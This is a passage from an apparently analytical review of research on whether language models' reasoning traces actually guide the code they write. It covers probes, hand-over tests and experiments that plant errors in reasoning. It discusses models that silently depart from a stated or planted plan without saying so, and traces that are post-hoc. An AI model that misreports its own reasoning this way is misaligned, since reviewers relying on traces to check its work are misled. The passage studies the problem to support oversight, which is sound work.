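One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python has index 1. Just before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the `1` that would appear eight tokens later in `key=lambda x: x[1]`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Another task asked for tetrahedral numbers, which the model calculated with the formula `(n*(n+1)*(n+2))//6`. A feature that promoted the `2` was active as early as the word "find" in the task description. Without that feature, the model switched to a recursive method that gave wrong answers.

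The model planned on some tasks but improvised on similar ones, and it sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. It also improvised a rhyming couplet that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had planned in earlier research. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, although it studied artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text, not code.

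These internal plans are much narrower than a stated plan. A feature for the digit 1 can affect how a line begins, but it doesn't describe how the whole program will work. The method would also be hard to use on a reasoning model. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be drawing on the earlier text. A reasoning trace that says "return 0.0 if nothing is left" would create this problem for `0.0`, and a trace with draft code would create it for nearly every token.

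Coding agents, which work on a program over many steps by reading files, editing code and running tests, show signs of longer-range planning. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, over 22,714 attempts at real software problems. They trained probes to predict whether the current version of the program would parse, pass all its tests, fail fewer tests than at the start, or break something that used to work. The best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.50 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

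Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties of later versions of the program, and these did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. The researchers interpret this as evidence that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written. But each label stays the same until the next edit, and the median attempt had 52 steps and only two edits. The program 25 steps later is therefore often the same as the current one, and a probe could predict its label even if the agent anticipated nothing. A probe could also pick up signs that a problem is easy, and so likely to be solved, rather than any plan for solving it. No problem appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not do well by memorising particular problems, but it could still do well by recognising easy ones.

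A stricter test would use only cases in which an edit changes the label, and compare how well the probe and the agent's written reasoning predict the change. If the probe did better, the hidden states would contain information about the coming edit that a reader of the reasoning would miss.

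## Removing, reordering and handing over the reasoning

Researchers can experiment on the reasoning text without access to a model's hidden states. They can leave it out, cut it short, move it after the code or give it to another model, and then run the resulting programs. The results help show how much a reader can learn about the code from the reasoning, and whether the code depends on that reasoning.

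### Information beyond the request

Conditional mutual information measures what a trace adds to the request. It is based on entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. With X for the request, C for the reasoning trace and Y for the program, the formula is:

```
I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) - H(Y|X,C)
```

H(Y|X) is a reader's uncertainty about the program after reading only the request, and H(Y|X,C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after also reading the trace.

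Suppose a model receives the request for `average_valid` many times, and its programs differ only in the divisor. Half of them divide by the count of valid readings and half by the length of the list. Half of the traces plan each divisor, and the program uses the planned one 90% of the time. Then:

```
H(Y|X)   = 1 bit
H(Y|X,C) = -(0.9 × log2 0.9 + 0.1 × log2 0.1) = 0.47 bits
I(Y;C|X) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 bits
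```

The trace removes about half of the uncertainty. This measures how well the trace predicts the program, but not how well the two align. If the program always used the divisor that was not in the trace's plan, the trace would supply the full 1 bit, because a reader could learn to expect the opposite. If the model wrote the same correct program every time, even a perfectly matching plan would supply no information, because there would be no uncertainty to remove. The predictive information can also lie outside the trace's statements. *Playing Psychic*, for example, represents each trace as a tree and trains a simple model on the trees to predict accuracy on coding tasks.

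The quantity is hard to calculate for real programs because a model can write the same function in a huge number of ways. One could compare the log-probability of a program with and without its trace, like the deletion score for single steps. But H(Y|X) should reflect all the traces the model might have written, and a model may behave differently with no trace at all.

### Pass rates as a stand-in

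Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, build their study around this formula but never estimate it. Instead, they measure the share of programs that pass all tests on the first attempt. They also take Y to be the correct code, not the code the model writes.

Pass rate doesn't measure how well a trace predicts the model's program. If a trace plans the wrong divisor and the model follows it exactly, the trace is highly informative about the program but lowers the pass rate. Giving a model reasoning can also reduce its pass rate, whereas mutual information is never negative. Jin and colleagues attribute such falls to poor reasoning increasing uncertainty about the correct code. A single trace can increase that uncertainty, but traces can't do so on average, because a reader can always ignore them. A lower pass rate therefore shows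 that the model used the reasoning badly.

The researchers tested six models, with 7 billion to 480 billion parameters where the size is public, on six sets of Python problems. They compared five prompting methods. The pass rates here are calculated from the 36 individual results for each method:

| Method | Writer of the reasoning | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for code | None | 53.8% |
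| "Let's think step by step" | The model itself | 52.0% |
| Plan that divides the task into subtasks | GPT-5-Mini | 57.7% |
| Plan in a fixed template | GPT-5-Mini | 56.6% |
| Long reasoning with self-correction | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% |

The abstract reports an average gain of 5–12% from the two planning methods. The table shows gains of 3.9 and 2.8 percentage points, or about 7% and 5% in relative terms.

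Only the step-by-step prompt has the models use their own reasoning, and it lowered the average score. Jin and colleagues report a drop for every model, but they appear to have swapped the averages with and without the prompt for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5. In the individual results, these two models, the weakest of the six, improved by about a point each, and the other four got worse.

Weak models gained the most from being given another model's reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, GPT-3.5's score rose from 45.7% to 58.4%, while GPT-5's rose only from 59.8% to 61.3%.

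The content of the borrowed reasoning mattered too. On problems in 12 programming languages, the models passed about 72% of the time without reasoning, 77% with templated plans from GPT-5-Mini, and 69% with plans in the same template from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The weaker plans were also shorter, at about 150 tokens against 380, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plan quality. But the drop below 72% suggests that the models were using the plans, since they would have done better by ignoring the weaker ones.

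### One model with and without its trace

Comparing different prompts also changes the instructions. Qwen3-32B avoids this problem because it has an official switch that turns its reasoning off without changing its weights. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, ran it five times in each setting on two sets of function-writing problems and one set of real bugs:

| Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Runs with a significant difference |
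|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (164 functions) | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro (374 functions) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy (328 bugs) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 |

Reasoning more than doubled the success rate on real bugs, though from a very low base. On the function-writing problems, the model could usually produce a passing program without a reasoning trace. On MBPP Pro, it used a median of more than 2,000 reasoning tokens per problem, and the gain may be due to chance. The trace could still have affected which of several correct programs the model wrote, but pass rates would not show that.

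Reasoning can also make code worse. Ghoshal, Abdelhalim and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in *Think Less, Code Better*. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning improved the base version's results by 13.4% but worsened the instruction-tuned version's by 15.2%. A drop that large is a sign of influence, just as a gain would be, but the influence could come from the changed prompt as well as the reasoning.

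### Code first, explanation second

A model trained on examples can learn to write the reasoning before the code or after it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the two parts in their training data and varied the order. Models trained to write the code first and explain it afterwards did 9.86% better in relative terms, which would raise a pass rate of 50% to about 55%. In their plain-language summary, they add that the usual order, with reasoning first, did not significantly improve the code.

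A model that writes its code before its explanation can't use the explanation to write the code. Any benefit from explanations must then come from training, where learning to predict them may have changed the model's parameters in a way that also improved its code. Because the explanation comes after the code, it is post-hoc even if it describes every detail of the program correctly.

This finding weakens the common argument that reasoning must be guiding the code because training on it improves the code. It doesn't show that reasoning has no effect when it comes first. The study concerns models that learn from example solutions, and Qwen3-32B did gain from its traces on two of the three sets of tasks.

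Developers who want to use the trace for checking have a reason to keep the reasoning before the code, even if that order has drawbacks. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write shell scripts, strictly requires the model to plan before it writes the code, on the grounds that reasoning after the code would defeat the purpose of using the trace for audits. Putting the reasoning first allows it to influence the code but does not guarantee that it will. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) criticises the usual practice of doing all the thinking up front. Reasoning can also be placed partway through a program, where it could influence only the lines after it.

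### Cutting a trace short

If the model settles on its program early, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues had annotators label the purpose of each of 3,943 segments from 104 traces by four open reasoning models. When the task was to write a function, 43.0% of the segments chose or planned an implementation, 34.3% checked one and 17.1% interpreted the task. These traces often alternated between planning and checking. When the task was to fix a bug, 46.1% of the segments looked for the cause of the failure and only 4.8% checked a solution. The two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57), and the sample left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens, which are the most likely to contain unnecessary text.

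The researchers then cut 3,464 stored traces after the first 25%, 50% or 75%. They gave each shortened trace and the original task to Qwen3-32B, which wrote the program with its own reasoning switched off. As a baseline, the same model wrote programs from the full traces. This is a better baseline than the original programs, because comparing against those would mix the effect of the missing text with the effect of writing the answer again.

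The pass rates on HumanEval Pro are below. The column for no trace comes from the five earlier runs with reasoning off:

| Source of the trace | No trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.1% | 72.0% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 72.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.1% | 76.4% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
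| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.1% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.4% |

Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss from removing half of a trace, but this is weak evidence that the second half is unnecessary. With only 164 problems, their test detected the effect of removing all of Qwen3-32B's reasoning in just two of five runs. It could easily miss the effect of removing half, especially after a correction that made it stricter to account for 180 comparisons.

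The loss also looks larger when compared with the results for no trace. Qwen3-32B's full traces raised the pass rate by 5.7 points and the first halves by 3.1, so cutting the traces in half lost nearly half of the benefit. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the first halves worked as well as the full traces. On MBPP Pro, the full traces changed the pass rate by at most about two points in either direction, so there was little benefit to lose. On BugsInPy, no condition exceeded 8.7%, which is too low to support a conclusion.

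### Traces that already contain the program

A shortened trace may work because it states a good plan, or because the model has already written the program in it. Qwen3-32B produced one 7,430-token trace for a 12-line program that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The trace includes 1,541 tokens of drafting code and 2,923 of revising it. It contains the complete function, followed by another 211 tokens of checking.

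The draft-code confound arises when a trace contains the final program. The remaining uncertainty about the program, H(Y|X,C), is then close to zero, and conditional mutual information is near its maximum. Another model can also reproduce the program by copying it. Neither result shows that the prose in the trace predicts the program. For example, if the plan is to divide by the number of valid readings but the draft divides by `len(readings)`, a reader who trusts the draft over the plan can still predict the faulty program perfectly.

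Huang and colleagues left the draft code in their shortened traces. They also tested a rule that cuts each trace shortly after the first complete function with a return statement. On the function-writing problems, this kept 54% to 69% of the trace on average, and the pass rate stayed within three points of the rate with the full trace. Many of the traces cut at 50% probably contained a complete function too, so the results can't show whether the first half of the prose would have been enough.

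The confound may also affect the gains from giving one model another model's reasoning. On HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised GPT-3.5's pass rate from 68.3% to 95.7%, the same rate GPT-5 achieved without that reasoning. GPT-3.5 may have followed a good explanation, but if DeepSeek-R1's traces contained finished functions, it could have scored as well by copying them.

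A fairer test would use only the prose before the first draft. It could still underestimate the plan's role, because the model may have used the plan to write the draft and then copied the draft into its answer. Reporting results for the prose alone, the draft alone and both together would show whether the prose contains useful information that the draft lacks. Even if it doesn't, the plan might have produced the draft.

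### Handing the reasoning to another model

In a hand-over test, one model writes the reasoning and another writes the program from it. Huang and colleagues' baseline is such a test for three of their four source models. Given the full reasoning traces, Qwen3-32B came within 0.6 percentage points of the source model's own pass rate on both sets of function-writing problems.

The match held even when it lowered the pass rate. On MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B passed 68.1% of the time without a reasoning trace but only 66.0% with traces from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose own pass rate was 65.8%. Qwen3-32B seems to have repeated some of the other model's mistakes, though the drop is small and the traces included draft code.

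Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, turned the hand-over into a training method, TraceLift. A planner writes the reasoning, and a separate executor, whose parameters stay fixed, receives the problem and the reasoning and writes the program. The executor also attempts the problem without the reasoning. The difference in its pass rate is the uplift, which the researchers estimated from three attempts in each condition. The planner's reward is:

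```
uplift = pass rate with the reasoning - pass rate without it

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the program passes, otherwise 0)
         + 0.5 × quality score × uplift
```

The quality score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that sees only the problem and the reasoning. Suppose the executor solves a problem once in three attempts on its own and every time with the planner's text, which gets a quality score of 0.9. The uplift is 0.67 and the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.80. If the executor already solves the problem every time, the uplift can't be positive, so the reward is at most 0.5 however high the quality score is. If the reasoning makes the executor fail, the uplift is negative and a higher quality score lowers the reward.

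This fixes a weakness of ReCode, whose reward gave full credit to well-written reasoning that the program had not used. Han and colleagues also took more care to keep draft code out of the reasoning. They removed code blocks and lines with markers such as `def` and `return` from the reasoning used to train the reward model, and one part of the reward model's score penalises text that gives away the program. This discourages the planner from writing the program but doesn't prevent it. By the end of training, the planner's traces averaged 136 tokens, which is enough for a short function.

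The average pass rates on four code benchmarks were:

| Models | Untrained planner | Planner trained on test results alone | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% |

Because the executor never changed, any real improvement must come from the planner's text. This is good evidence that the reasoning causally influences the executor's program. In one example, a function counts vowels, and *y* counts only at the end of a word. The untrained planner tended to leave out the rule for *y*. The planner trained on test results could include *y* among the ordinary vowels and also add a separate rule for it, which led the executor to count it twice. The TraceLift planner kept *y* out of the ordinary vowels and gave it one separate rule.

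The table doesn't include results for the executor working alone, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning helped overall. During training on code with Qwen2.5-7B, the average uplift rose from about three percentage points in the first 100 steps to about eight at the end.

The size of the advantage over training on test results alone is less certain. When Han and colleagues estimated the uplift from five attempts instead of three, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. They suggest that the more precise estimate made the reward too conservative. Random variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation, and it could also account for part of the 2.6-point advantage. But the advantage appeared for all three model families and on every benchmark, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

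Reasoning that reads well is evidently not always useful to another model. When the researchers added the quality score directly to the reward, without uplift, the average was 51.6%, slightly below training on test results alone. Taking the quality scores from an untrained judge model worked no better, even with uplift in the reward, and the judge gave full marks to 95.5% of the traces.

### What a successful hand-over establishes

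A successful hand-over shows that the text contains enough for another model to write a working program, as long as that model does better with the text than without it. It doesn't show that the first model used the text.

Liu, Li and colleagues' models write their explanations after their code, so the explanations can't have influenced it. A good explanation could still pass a hand-over test by helping a second model write the same function. A plan written before the code could also have no influence on it, if the program was already determined. In TraceLift's evaluation, the planner writes no program of its own, so there is no original program for the plan to influence. Training selects text that helps the executor, whether or not it reports how the planner would have solved the problem.

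A hand-over can also succeed when the first model's program contradicts its plan. A competent second model, given the original plan for `average_valid`, would probably write a correct program even though the first model did not. The second model's pass rate therefore measures the quality of the plan. Comparing the two programs' outputs, as suggested earlier, would better test whether the plan predicts what the first model wrote.

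A failure is also hard to interpret, because the second model may have caused it. Jin and colleagues gave the same plans to weaker and stronger models from the same family and examined 174 cases in which only one of the two passed. The stronger model passed in about two thirds of them. In 37 of the cases, the plan was sound but the failing program had an error such as a missing import, an inconsistent variable name or a wrong function signature.

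TraceLift's planner and executor come from the same model family, so the planner could learn phrasing that helps the executor but means little to a person. Giving the reasoning to an unrelated model or a human programmer would be a stricter test of whether the text helps because of its plain meaning. Even this test would show only what a reader can do with the reasoning. To find out whether the model that wrote the reasoning uses it, researchers have to change the text, for instance by planting an error, and return it to that model.

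## Planting errors in the reasoning

Suppose a model has to write `min_coins(coins, amount)`, which returns the smallest number of coins that add up to an amount. On its own, it works out a sound method and writes a working program. A researcher then gives it the same request but begins its reasoning trace with a flawed plan, which is to keep taking the largest coin that still fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, this greedy method makes 6 out of 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 needs only two coins. The model continues the trace and writes a program.

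If the new program uses the greedy method, the planted text influenced it, because nothing else in the input changed. If the new program still works, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the plan, noticed the error and fixed it. It may fix the error openly, by writing that the greedy method fails for 6. Or it may make a silent correction and write this program without mentioning the greedy method's flaw:

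```python
def min_coins(coins, amount):
    best = [0] + [float("inf")] * amount
    for total in range(1, amount + 1):
        for coin in coins:
            if coin <= total:
                best[total] = min(best[total], best[total - coin] + 1)
    return best[amount]
```

The program uses dynamic programming, which solves the problem for every smaller amount first and builds on those answers. It returns 2 for the example, but a reader of the plan would expect 3.

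### How RFEval scores an output

Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *RFEval*, using 7,186 problems in seven areas and twelve open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The 861 code problems come from LiveCodeBench and from DS-1000, a collection of data-science questions. OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed reasoning for each problem. For code, o3 was told to introduce a subtle error, continue confidently, and stop before giving a complete program. This largely avoids the draft-code confound, since the planted text describes an approach but contains no finished function to copy. The researchers put the text directly after the marker that opens the model's thinking, so it looked like the start of the model's own trace.

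The score compares stances, which are the answers that passages support, such as option B in a legal question. For code, the stances are "correct" and "incorrect", plus "I don't know" for reasoning that reaches no conclusion. The o3 model judged the stance of the reasoning and of any explanation that followed it. The program's stance is "correct" if it passes all the public tests and "incorrect" if it fails any.

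An output has **stance consistency** if each part supports the same stance as the part before it, or openly identifies what was wrong with that part. The planted text has **causal influence** if it changes the stance of the model's later reasoning or of its final answer. The score combines the two:

```
faithful = the original output is consistent
           AND the output after planting is consistent
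           AND the stance of the reasoning or the answer changed
```

The researchers also apply a contrast condition, counting a problem only if the planted reasoning has a different stance from the model's original reasoning. Otherwise there would be no change to look for. Coverage is the share of problems that meet this condition. A code problem is usually excluded because the model's original reasoning was already wrong. This happens even if the planted reasoning proposes a completely different wrong algorithm, since both have the stance "incorrect".

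Applying these definitions to `min_coins`, and assuming that the model's original reasoning and program were correct, gives the following verdicts:

| Reasoning after the planted text | Program | Consistent | Influence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the greedy method | Greedy, fails | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Explains why the greedy method fails | Dynamic programming, passes | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
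| Switches method without comment | Dynamic programming, passes | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Accepts the greedy method | Dynamic programming, passes | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Accepts the greedy method | Greedy, passes because the tests use only coins of 1, 5 and 10 | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Accepts the greedy method | Dynamic programming with an indexing bug, fails | Yes | Yes | Faithful |

The verdicts in the last two rows are wrong because they treat test results as the program's stance. A model that follows the greedy plan exactly is judged "unfaithful" if the tests are too weak to expose the flaw, and a model that abandons the plan is judged "faithful" if its different algorithm happens to have a bug. RFEval never checks which algorithm the program uses, so it can miss a change of algorithm, the change that matters most when comparing a plan with its code.

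The second row shows a more basic problem. A reader of the trace would want the model to explain the error and then fix it, but doing so returns the model to its original stance, so the formula gives a result of no causal influence. An open correction can count as faithful only if it leads to a stance different from the original. That is possible in a legal question with four options, but it will rarely happen when the only definite stances are "correct" and "incorrect".

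### Why code has the lowest score

Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Task | Problems | Coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 861 | 0.63 | 24.18% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,029 | 0.87 | 28.06% |
| Context understanding | 1,093 | 0.91 | 51.66% |
| Table reasoning | 939 | 0.75 | 57.92% |
| Paper review | 1,075 | 0.47 | 58.03% |
| Logical reasoning | 1,107 | 0.74 | 58.28% |
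| Legal decisions | 1,082 | 0.75 | 70.17% |

Han, Lee and Do argue that scores are low for code and mathematics because one wrong step ruins a program or a calculation. To succeed, the model has to depart from the flawed reasoning, and it often does so without stating the change. A flawed legal argument can more easily reach a plausible conclusion.

Their breakdown of the failures suggests a different emphasis, since they attribute 51.4% of the unfaithful code outputs to a lack of causal influence, 29.2% to inconsistency after planting and 12.7% to inconsistency in the original output. Under the contrast condition, the planted reasoning disagrees with the model's original reasoning, so a model that still ends up with its original stances must have rejected the planted error somewhere. Every output without causal influence is therefore a correction, either open or silent.

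The researchers do not say how they classified outputs that failed more than one condition. If the 51.4% failed only on causal influence, they were all consistent and therefore open corrections, which would make up about 39% of all the code outputs that counted. If some were also inconsistent, there were fewer open corrections. Either way, 24.18% is not the share of outputs in which the code matched the reasoning.

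For code, the figure is closer to the share of outputs in which the planted error misled the model and made its program fail. The scores of individual models are consistent with this. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest code score, 38.25%, and the lowest coverage on code, 0.45. Its low coverage suggests that its own reasoning was often wrong, and a weaker model is probably easier to mislead. Magistral-Small had the lowest code score, 12.32%.

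Models also wrote much more after the planted passage when the task was code than when it was a legal decision. Average outputs ranged from about 3,200 to 8,800 tokens for code and from 330 to 570 for legal decisions, so models writing code had much more opportunity to find the error before committing to an answer.

When no error was planted, the reasoning and the program usually had the same stance. On code, they matched in 95.6% of outputs from Qwen3-32B and 87.2% from the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The low scores therefore mainly reflect what happens after an error is planted, not frequent contradictions in ordinary outputs.

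Whether a correction counts as open or silent depends on o3's label for whether the model identified the flaw. o3 agreed with human annotators on this label with a kappa of 0.70, the same as the annotators' agreement with each other, and on stances with a kappa of 0.92. Treating the whole trace as one block makes consistency easier to achieve. In a pilot study that checked every step separately, Qwen3-32B's score over all seven tasks fell from 73.3% to 47.2%.

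### Reinforcement learning and faithfulness

Han, Lee and Do also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example solutions. The reinforcement learning in this comparison mainly rewards a correct final answer in the right format. The scores were:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
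| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo-7B and 10.5 for Olmo-3-7B. Coverage barely changed, so the drop isn't due to a very different selection of problems. The researchers suggest that a reward for correct answers doesn't train a model to keep its reasoning consistent with its answers.

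These figures pool all seven tasks, and the drop may not apply to code. The study doesn't give a code score for MiMo-7B after supervised fine-tuning alone, but the two versions with reinforcement learning score nearly the same on code, 21.20% with supervised fine-tuning beforehand and 20.83% without. Over all tasks, those two versions differ by more than 12 points. Much of that gap comes from mathematics, where they score 7.12% and 33.50%, respectively.

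Better error correction could also explain part of the drop. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer even after an early mistake, and RFEval counts a return to the original answer as a lack of causal influence. That failure accounts for 69% of the unfaithful outputs from the MiMo version with both kinds of training. Without separate figures for open and silent corrections, the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning made the traces less informative or the models harder to mislead.

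### Wrong plans in code repair

*Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) planted errors in the instructions for repairing a program. The study sent 1,844 requests for two synthetic tasks, each of which added a buggy new feature to a real Python package. Every request could include a hypothesis about the cause of the bug and a plan for changing the code. Skarich made one or both wrong.

The first package, PersistQueue, stores a queue of records on disk. The new function claims several records at once, and if the database fails partway through, all of them must remain unclaimed. One wrong hypothesis is that marking each claimed record as "ready" again is as good as cancelling the whole operation. The matching plan is to collect the records' identifiers and, after an error, reset the records one by one. Under this reasonable-looking plan, another program connected to the same queue can see the records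 become claimed and then unclaimed.

The other task is to find the shortest routes from several depots using Dijkstra's algorithm. The depot where a route starts determines which roads it may use. One wrong plan runs the ordinary search and then discards any shortest route that breaks the rules. By then, the search may already have dropped a longer route that was allowed.

Skarich prepared eleven wrong ideas for PersistQueue and eight for the routing task, and confirmed that a direct implementation of each one fails. The main comparison was between requests with a wrong hypothesis and a correct plan, and requests with a correct hypothesis and a wrong plan. These are the failure rates among requests that produced a program:

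| Task | Wrong hypothesis, correct plan | Correct hypothesis, wrong plan | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersistQueue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) | 32.2 points |
| Dijkstra | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) | 28.9 points |

In the last column, both conditions have the same mix of models and wrong ideas. The 95% intervals are 27.0 to 38.8 points for PersistQueue and 21.1 to 38.6 for Dijkstra, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. When the plan was already wrong, making the hypothesis wrong too added only 6.3 and 2.2 points, and the 2.2-point increase could easily be due to chance.

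The average for PersistQueue understates the effect of a wrong plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced only two working programs for this task across all conditions, so a wrong plan could hardly make its results worse. Without Haiku, the two remaining models, both GPT models, failed about 3% to 4% of the time with a wrong hypothesis and 43% to 44% of the time with a wrong plan (calculated by subtracting Haiku's programs from the published counts).

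A plan is closer to the code than a hypothesis, which may be why it matters more. "Reset each record after an error" can become a line of Python almost directly, whereas a model given an explanation of the bug still has to choose a repair. But the difference combines the harm of a wrong plan with the benefit of a correct one, because the requests with a wrong hypothesis also contained a correct plan, which may have prevented some failures. Only 45 programs came from requests in which both parts were correct, and the study does not report their failure rate separately.

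### What the failures had in common

Different wrong plans tended to break different parts of the program. Skarich measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. The association between the wrong plan and the kind of failure was 0.475 for PersistQueue and 0.314 for Dijkstra.

For three of the wrong plans in PersistQueue, the results were:

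| Wrong plan | Programs | No fault found | Partial work visible to others | Visible, and poor recovery | Broad failure | Checks incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset each record after an error | 25 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete the records and insert copies | 25 | 24% | 44% | 28% | 0% | 4% |
| Skip the record that failed and continue | 24 | 17% | 0% | 38% | 17% | 29% |

Nearly every program written with the first plan exposed partial work to other connections, which is exactly the fault that plan would produce. This suggests that the models implemented the plan, but it doesn't prove it, because other plans led to the same fault. One of them updated the right number of records but could lose track of which ones, and 21 of its 25 programs also had the fault.

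Skarich inspected only twelve programs by hand. Eleven, including all six that passed, contained a substantial change related to the planted idea. This sample is too small and selective to show how often models adopted a wrong plan. Because the planted plans came from outside the model, the study measures how supplied guidance affects code, not whether a model follows its own plan.

### Do the two studies disagree?

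The results of RFEval and *Poison Valleys* are both consistent with planted reasoning changing a substantial minority of programs, although their headline findings seem to conflict. In RFEval, models seldom followed an error to a failing program, but roughly a quarter of code outputs count as faithful, mostly because the planted error misled the model. In *Poison Valleys*, a wrong plan raised the failure rate by about 30 points.

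The studies also count failures differently. Skarich counts every failing program, whatever the cause, and more than half of the routing programs failed even with a correct plan. RFEval counts a failing program as faithful only if the reasoning before it is also wrong. It is fairer to compare the programs that passed despite a wrong plan. They must have departed from the plan, because direct implementations of it fail. They made up 45% of the programs for PersistQueue and 17% for Dijkstra. Skarich does not separate programs that openly rejected the plan from those that silently replaced it.

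Where the error appears probably matters as well. RFEval inserts it at the start of the model's own thinking, where models often reconsider what they have written. A plan supplied with the task is easier to treat as an instruction. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tests such guidance with an instruction, written in the style of a senior developer, that confidently places the fault in the wrong part of a program. According to Skarich's summary, such instructions can damage a program in ways that the model doesn't later repair.

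But models don't always defer to text they didn't write. Han, Lee and Do could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of commercial models, so they presented it as an earlier reply to a mathematics problem and asked the model to continue. GPT-5.1 scored 13.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.72%. The models sometimes called the planted text "the user's reasoning" and criticised it. The researchers rightly exclude these results from their main comparison, because the scores may reflect how a model treats someone else's argument.

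How easy the flaw is to detect could matter even more than where it is. A model can expose the flaw in the greedy method for `min_coins` by working through a few small examples in its trace. The flaw in the PersistQueue plan appears only if the database fails at the wrong moment while another connection is reading from it, so a model that checks the plan against ordinary cases will miss it.

RFEval's planted errors in code may also have been less convincing than its other errors. An automatic check by GPT-5 removed 36% of the code errors before the experiment, compared with 10% of those for legal decisions. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining errors and accepted the code errors in 13 of 20 judgements, compared with all 20 for legal decisions. Pairs of reviewers agreed about the code errors only half the time.

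Researchers could measure the effect of visibility by planting different types of error in the same trace. Han and colleagues created suitable examples, with flaws that included a wrong algorithm, a missing edge case, an off-by-one error and a false invariant (a condition the program wrongly assumes will always hold). They used these examples to train TraceLift's reward model to recognise bad reasoning, so their results don't show which errors would reach the code.

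Testing the effect of position would require putting the same wrong plan in the prompt for some runs and in the model's thinking for others. Neither study did this. They also used different models and tasks, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

### Is silent correction a fault?

Silent correction helps a user who only wants working code, because a program that ignores a wrong plan for `min_coins` is better than one that follows it. Training a model to carry out its mistakes would make the trace more predictive but the software worse. RFEval's code score would therefore be a bad training target, since it gives credit for being misled and usually gives none for an open correction.

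Silent correction is a fault for someone who uses the trace to check the model's work. The reader may reject a good program because its plan is bad. Worse, a reader who has seen several harmless mismatches may start ignoring them and miss one in which the model silently departs from a good plan. The trace alone doesn't show which kind of mismatch has occurred.

The consequences are more serious when the plan came from a person. Suppose a developer tells a model to repair PersistQueue by resetting each record, and the model writes a transaction instead without saying so. The repair works, but the developer still believes that resetting records is safe and may use the same method elsewhere. The model could prevent this with one short sentence explaining that other connections could see the temporary changes.

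Open correction helps both kinds of user, so it makes sense to report it separately from silent correction and from following the error. RFEval already collects most of the labels this requires. The label "silent correction" should also require that something is corrected. In the study's example of silent correction, gpt-oss-20b receives a flawed argument about an auction "without reserve". It moves from one reason to another for why the seller could withdraw a piano after a bid, without acknowledging the change. Both answers are wrong, because under US commercial law, goods in such an auction generally can't be withdrawn once someone has bid.

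### Does planting an error change how the model works?

A deeper objection is that a planted error may change how a model uses its reasoning. The experiment would then measure how the model handles altered reasoning, which may be a poor guide to how it uses unaltered reasoning.

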